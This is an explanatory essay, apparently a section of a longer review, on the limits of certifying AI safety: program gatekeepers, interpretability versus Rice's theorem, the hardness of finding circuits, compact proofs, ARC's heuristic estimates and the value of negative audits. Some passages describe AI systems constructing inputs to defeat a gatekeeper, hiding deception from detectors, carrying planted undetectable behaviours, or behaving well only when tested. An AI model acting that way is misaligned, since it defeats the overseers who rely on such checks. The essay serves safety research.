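Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, examines the limits of this answer by considering an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that admits only those with evidence a machine can check in finite time. As with "never outputs the secret", a procedure can confirm every violation of the rule "never perform a forbidden action" but not every case of compliance. So no such gatekeeper can admit every safe program while rejecting every unsafe one.

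Confidentiality is harder still to check. Suppose a program must publish the same report no matter which of two secret memos it receives. If the two reports match so far, they might differ later, and if one is shorter, the program might just be writing it more slowly. So in general, a procedure can't confirm that a program keeps the secret or that it leaks it.

Pérez-Acle also proves that any sound rulebook of n bits leaves out some permitted program only about n bits long. A time limit makes every rule decidable, but any checker that is always correct must run for nearly the whole limit on some programs.

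However, a gatekeeper does not have to classify every program. It only needs a checkable list that contains every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. It can admit or refuse any other program. If a company's agent only has to convert files between known formats, the list can be short and the gatekeeper can refuse everything else.

Pérez-Acle simulated 2.2 million random programs and found that the obstruction came from deliberately constructed cases and was not typical. Random programs are a poor sample of what an AI system would write, and a system trying to get past the gatekeeper could construct hard cases on purpose. But a gatekeeper that requires proof rejects any program it cannot verify. It therefore also rejects some safe programs, which will be a bigger problem for a general agent than for a file converter. A general agent also sends messages and spends money, and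 for many of those actions nobody has yet specified what a proof would have to show.

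## Judging what interpretability can establish

Some researchers look inside a network rather than trying to prove it safe, hoping to explain its behaviour and find problems that its outputs do not reveal. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, described the goal as an "MRI for AI". The scan he has in mind would show whether a model tends to lie, seeks power or is vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round its safety rules. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

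The newsletter Noetic Engines replied that Rice's theorem limits what this project can achieve. It argues that if a network can carry out any computation, no way of reading its internals can guarantee a complete account of its future behaviour. It concludes that a fully transparent and predictable artificial general intelligence is provably impossible, and warns lawmakers not to treat full interpretability as an engineering problem that enough money will solve.

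### Prediction and explanation

The newsletter's conclusion is partly right about an agent with unlimited time and outside memory, because no procedure can predict such an agent's actions for every prompt. The conclusion does not apply to a single forward pass.

This limit would remain even if people understood the agent perfectly. The developers of the Python interpreter can explain every line of it, yet no procedure can tell, for every Python program, whether the interpreter will finish running it. Noetic Engines treats "fully transparent" and "fully predictable" as one goal, but the theorem limits only predictability.

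Most of what Amodei hopes for is also weaker than what the theorem excludes. A scan with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems may still miss some, as an unsound bug finder does. But he also suggests that looking inside models might make it possible to "systematically block all jailbreaks", which is a claim about all inputs. The theorem does not rule out such a guarantee for a model with a limited context window, but a scan that usually works would not establish one.

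Gurushankar and Grover (2021) make the argument formal in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*. Their motivation comes from neuroscience, where doctors implant electrodes to treat depression or addiction. They count a system as understood only if someone can write a short program that names the smallest set of changes needed to make it behave in a desired way. They prove that no procedure can do this for every system if each part of a system can store any of infinitely many symbols. Such a procedure would recognise when a system already behaves as desired, because the smallest set of changes would then be empty, and so it would decide a semantic property.

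*Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) similarly extends Rice's theorem to an idealised class of recurrent networks. Neither result applies to a network that stores its values in a fixed number of bits and stops after a fixed number of steps.

### What one can ask about a network

Whether any of these limits matters depends on the question. Whether a model outputs the number 4711 for any text that fits in its context window is a semantic question, but for a single forward pass the only obstacle to answering it is the amount of computation required.

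A researcher might ask how a model arrives at "Austin" when a user asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Amodei describes how Anthropic's researchers traced this. Activity that represents "Dallas" triggers activity that represents "Texas", which together with "capital" triggers "Austin". Another model could give the same answer because it had memorised the whole question. Two networks with identical outputs can reach them in different ways, so how a network reaches its answer is not a semantic property, and Rice's theorem does not cover it. A computer can record every number in a forward pass, but it is hard to find a description of the process that is both short and true.

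A third person might want to know whether the model would help conceal a fraud if it believed nobody was watching. As with honesty, nobody has a formal definition of this, so even running the model on every possible text would not settle the question. The main difficulty is the missing definition, rather than undecidability or the amount of computation required. The available evidence consists of examples, tests and perhaps a mechanism that seems to be at work in all of them.

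### The cost of finding a circuit

A common way to explain a network's behaviour is to find a circuit, a part of the network that is responsible for it. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, define a circuit as a subset of the neurons together with the connections between them. They study multilayer perceptrons, which are plain layers of neurons and also a component of transformers.

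One of their queries takes a network, an input and a number u. The task is to find a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output on this input as the whole network. Suppose that, on some input, five neurons contribute 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 to a total, and the network answers "yes" if the total is at least 6. The two neurons that contribute 3 each are enough. A program that removes neurons one at a time, as long as the answer stays "yes", might remove those two first. The remaining three neurons are all needed to reach 6, so the program would stop with a larger circuit than necessary.

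Sorting the contributions would solve this small case. In a larger network, a neuron's effect can depend on which others remain, so one may have to try combinations. A set of 1,000 neurons has about 3 × 10⁴¹ subsets of size 20. Adolfi and colleagues prove that the query is NP-complete. The version that requires the circuit to match the network on every input belongs to a class that researchers believe is harder. A computer can check a proposed circuit on one input by running it once, but checking it on all inputs is a hard verification problem.

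Accepting an approximate answer does not help in general. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within an arbitrarily small percentage of the smallest size. Nor can a fast method be right with high probability on every instance, or right on all but a few. The problem remains hard even when the network's depth, the size of its weights or the size of the circuit is limited.

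| Query | For given inputs | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A circuit of limited size that reproduces the output | NP-complete | Harder than NP-complete, as far as anyone knows |
| A limited set of neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A limited set of neurons that carries the output over when someone copies its activity from one run into another | NP-complete | NP-hard |
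| A limited set of neurons that overlaps every circuit sufficient for the behaviour | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Whether the output survives the removal of any k neurons from a given group | Hard in general, feasible if the group is small | Hard in general |
| A circuit that reproduces the output, with one neuron it cannot do without | Polynomial time | Open |
| Neurons that respond strongly to one list of inputs and weakly to another | Polynomial time | Open |

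The query in the second-to-last row asks for little enough that a program can answer it quickly. If neurons are removed one at a time in any fixed order, the output is right at the start and, we assume, wrong once all of them are gone, so at some point removing one more neuron must change it from right to wrong. The program can find such a point by repeatedly halving the interval, which takes about 20 runs for a million neurons. The neurons that remain just before that removal form a circuit that reproduces the output, and the removed neuron is essential to the circuit. The circuit may contain many useless neurons, but the answer is correct and gives an experimenter a place to intervene.

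Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular tools for finding circuits solve something like this easier query. One such tool tests components one by one and removes those with little effect on behaviour. This would explain why its circuits are often useful but can contain superfluous parts or fail on new inputs. A circuit that matches the network only on a test set can easily be mistaken for an explanation of the whole behaviour.

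### Ordinary networks and hostile ones

These are worst-case results, and Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easy to find. But they think the evidence so far points the other way, because existing tools often give conflicting results and find circuits that do not reproduce the behaviour.

People can deliberately make a behaviour hard to find. Compiled programs are usually easy to disassemble, but malware often is not, because its developers design it to resist analysis. For neural networks, cryptographic results show that, under widely accepted assumptions, some planted behaviours are infeasible to detect by inspecting the weights.

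It is unclear which of these cases a trained network resembles. Training sometimes produces regular mechanisms. In one experiment, described below, 151 small networks trained from different random starting points all learned the same method. But training rewards good outputs and does nothing to make the internals easy to understand. Amodei reports that most individual neurons in language models respond to many unrelated words and concepts.

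Anthropic has also tested this directly. One team gave a model a hidden flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in its task, and several other teams tried to discover what was wrong. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools, so people can find at least some planted flaws. But these teams knew there was something to find, which an auditor of an ordinary model would not know.

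Developers can also make the problem harder by training a model until an internal detector for deception stops raising alarms. Training may have removed the deception, or it may have changed its internal form so that the detector misses it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, expects that a reliable detector would have to follow the training process and record each new structure as it appears, because it could in principle be hidden in the finished weights. ARC does not yet have a method for this, and one of its researchers writes that the group does not fully understand a single non-trivial example.

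### Turning an explanation into a proof

If people understand how a network works, they should be able to prove things about it with less computation. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tests this idea on 151 small transformers trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, so running a network on all of them proves exactly how often it is right. Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs, measuring length by the number of arithmetic operations.

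They first examined the weights. Each network has a single attention layer, which pays about 3.4 times as much attention to any number as to the number one smaller, almost regardless of their order in the input. The layer then copies what it attends to. Given 60, 57, 12 and 3, it pays about 41 times as much attention to the 60 as to the 57, so it outputs 60.

The longer of the two main types of proof uses little of the mechanism. Because attention computes a weighted average, a network that is right on certain simple inputs, with at most three different numbers, must also be right on mixed inputs made from the same numbers. The number of cases is then on the order of 64³ instead of 64⁴. The shorter proofs use the mechanism to replace the full table of attention scores with a simple rule based on the size of each number, and they assume the worst case for everything the rule leaves out.

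| Proof | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simple inputs | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the mechanism | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one technique for combining bounds | about 2 million | 34.9% |

All the guarantees are true, but the shorter proofs give weaker ones. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was generally stronger for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. A proof therefore also tests the explanation it is based on. A wrong or incomplete explanation leads to a weak guarantee, never a false one, whereas a persuasive account of a circuit without a proof can be wrong.

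Small unexplained remainders are the main obstacle. Suppose an explanation leaves 100 errors, each either +1 or −1. If the signs are random, the total is typically about 10, but without information about the signs, a proof must allow for 100. In a network, later computations multiply such errors together. When Gross and colleagues approximated each of several matrices separately, the worst-case bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing.

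*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes a later study of networks trained on group operations, which generalise addition. The study found that a more detailed explanation gave a stronger guarantee for the same length of proof. But people still had to write each proof by hand, so the paper sets out a way to derive one automatically from a crosscoder. A crosscoder is a second network trained to describe the activity in many layers of the first with one list of features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to recognisable concepts.

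The proof is short if one can follow each feature through the network separately, but features interact. If two of them contribute 2 and −1 to a ReLU neuron, the neuron outputs 1, while treating them separately and adding the results gives 2. Each layer adds errors of this kind and may enlarge those from earlier layers. On a 33-million-parameter language model that writes children's stories, the method gives a meaningful bound for a single layer but not for the whole model.

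The researchers then trained crosscoders to reduce these interactions. With these crosscoders, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved about 60% of a layer's performance, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. The errors are smaller but still too large for a proof about the model. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead uses the verifier α,β-CROWN to find circuits with guarantees that hold throughout a region of inputs. This method works only on networks small enough for the verifier.

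### Estimates based on a network's structure

ARC's researchers develop heuristic arguments, which are less certain than proofs but apply to more questions. These arguments treat quantities as unrelated unless someone points out a connection. For example, the argument that the Turing machine Antihydra almost certainly runs forever treats the odd and even numbers in the machine's sequence as if they came from coin tosses. Such an argument can be wrong, and people can improve it by accounting for structure it missed.

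The main purpose is to estimate the chance of rare disasters. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a hypothetical program that flags a model's output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. If each has a one-in-a-million chance and they are independent, the chance of all three is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this directly would take about 10¹⁸ runs of the model on random inputs, but about three million are enough to estimate the three chances separately. The 10⁻¹⁸ figure depends on independence, since the real chance would be one in a million if the three conditions always occurred together.

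ARC wants its estimates to be "mechanistic", a word it has not defined formally. Roughly, an estimate must follow from the network's structure and may not assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a function outputs either 0 or 1, and someone tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A statistician would guess that nearly all inputs give 1. A mechanistic estimator that otherwise expects an average of 0 would count only those 100 inputs as 1s, until someone supplies a reason for the pattern. This requirement is meant for models that behave well when people test them and badly elsewhere.

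*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) applies the same idea to training. An estimator given no explanation should treat a trained network as if its weights were random and predict that it performs badly. A good explanation of the network's structure should bring the estimate closer to the network's real performance.

ARC conjectures that, for every kind of network, some mechanistic method is at least as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computation, if it is given a suitable explanation of the particular network. The explanation could be as long as the network itself and as incomprehensible to people. It would be for an algorithm to use, whereas most interpretability research aims for explanations that people can understand.

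In May 2026 ARC reported a method that estimates the average output of a network with random weights without running the network. As ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains, the method passes an approximate description of the distribution of values through the network layer by layer, much as an interval analyzer passes ranges through a program. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the operations that sampling needs for the same accuracy. In some cases it also estimated, to within 30%, probabilities 100 times too small for sampling to measure with a similar amount of computation. The underlying paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), suggests that this could eventually help with training against rare errors.

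These networks are untrained, and ARC expects trained ones to be much harder to analyze. Its *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. Several of them find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For a network with 10 parameters and lists of two numbers, ARC worked out from the weights that it should fail about once in 13,000 attempts, which is very close to the measured rate. The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters.

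ARC only partly understood a network with 432 parameters, which handles lists of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. It worked out roughly what 5 of the network's 16 internal neurons compute. One, for example, stores the largest number seen so far, excluding the latest one. Most of the others have too many connections for this kind of analysis, and ARC could not turn its partial understanding into an estimate of the network's accuracy that is competitive with testing it.

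### How far explanations of language models reach

Most researchers who study large models accept partial explanations. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes current research as limited to toy models or small fragments of larger networks. According to Amodei, Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model released in 2024, but even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, Anthropic found at most about 3% of the concepts in Sonnet. The company's most capable models are more complicated.

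Researchers test a feature by changing it and observing the model's output. When Anthropic strengthened the feature associated with the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This shows that the feature influences the output, but not that the label "Golden Gate Bridge" covers everything the feature does.

A stricter check, described in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), tests a whole algorithm. Suppose someone believes that a network adds three numbers by first adding the first two. They run it on 1, 2, 3 and on 4, 5, 6, then copy the activity that supposedly stores the first sum from the second run into the first run. If they are right, the network should now output 9 + 3, which is 12. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) proposes general conditions that such explanations should meet, modelled on abstract interpretation. However,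 an abstract interpreter's descriptions must cover every value that can occur, while researchers usually test explanations of networks only on samples.

Researchers often explain a large model by training a replacement network that imitates one part of it using features that are easier to read, and then interpreting the replacement. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested how stable the results are on five families of small open models, including GPT-2 and versions of Gemma and Llama. In their opening example, the active features for a request about growing a pathogen describe pathogens, but after a small change of wording they describe workplace culture. An auditor who relied on these features would let the reworded request through.

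One study compared the 20 most active features before and after a change of wording. In the worst cases it found, averaged over a model's layers, replacing a single word with a synonym left roughly 11 to 18 of the 20 in place, depending on the model and type of replacement. Rephrasing the whole sentence left roughly 5 to 14. Some of this change may reflect the model's own behavior, since GPT-2 changed its prediction of the next word for 21% of the single-word replacements. An explanation that changes with the wording can therefore still be faithful to the model.

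To separate these two causes, Ladner and Althoff used a network verifier to bound how far a replacement can differ from the part it imitates, across a region that represents many rewordings. In GPT-2, these bounds grew so much in later layers that they doubt the features there still mean much. Retraining one replacement network reduced its bound by about 90%. Even then, they could prove only that two or three of the 20 features would stay among the most active. They analyzed each layer separately because verifiers cannot yet handle the whole model.

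### When a search finds nothing

An auditor may find no sign of deception in a model because the model does not deceive. But the relevant feature may also be undiscovered or have a misleading label. The deception may occur only in situations the auditor did not try, or be spread over many parts of the network that look harmless individually. With about 3% of the concepts identified, the chance that a search includes a particular concept could be very small, especially if the concept is rarely active.

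The value of a negative result depends on how often the search succeeds when there is something to find. Suppose 10% of models have a certain flaw, and a tool never raises false alarms. If it detects 90% of flawed models, a clean result lowers the chance of a flaw from 10% to about 1%. If it detects 30% of them, the chance falls only to about 7%. Researchers can measure the detection rate by planting flaws, as Anthropic did, although planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. The rate is also a poor guide to a model that someone has built to pass this particular search.

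*Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, a post by a researcher who used to hold the opposite view, argues that interpretability is not a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. Weak detection can still be useful as one source of evidence among several, as long as nobody treats a clean result as proof.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "We found a mechanism behind this output" | Changing the mechanism changes the output as predicted, including on inputs that played no part in finding it | The network may use another mechanism on other inputs |
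| "This mechanism explains the behaviour in general" | The explanation survives rewording and deliberate attempts to break it, or supports a proof with a useful bound | Without a proof, untested inputs may differ |
| "We found no sign of X" | A description of what the search covered, and the share of planted examples of X that it detects | X may take a form that the search misses |
| "X is very unlikely" | A probability estimate for a stated range of inputs, with the assumptions behind it | The assumptions may overlook a connection, or real inputs may differ |
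| "X is absent" | An exact definition of X and a proof that covers every allowed input to the network as it actually runs | The definition may not capture what people meant by X |
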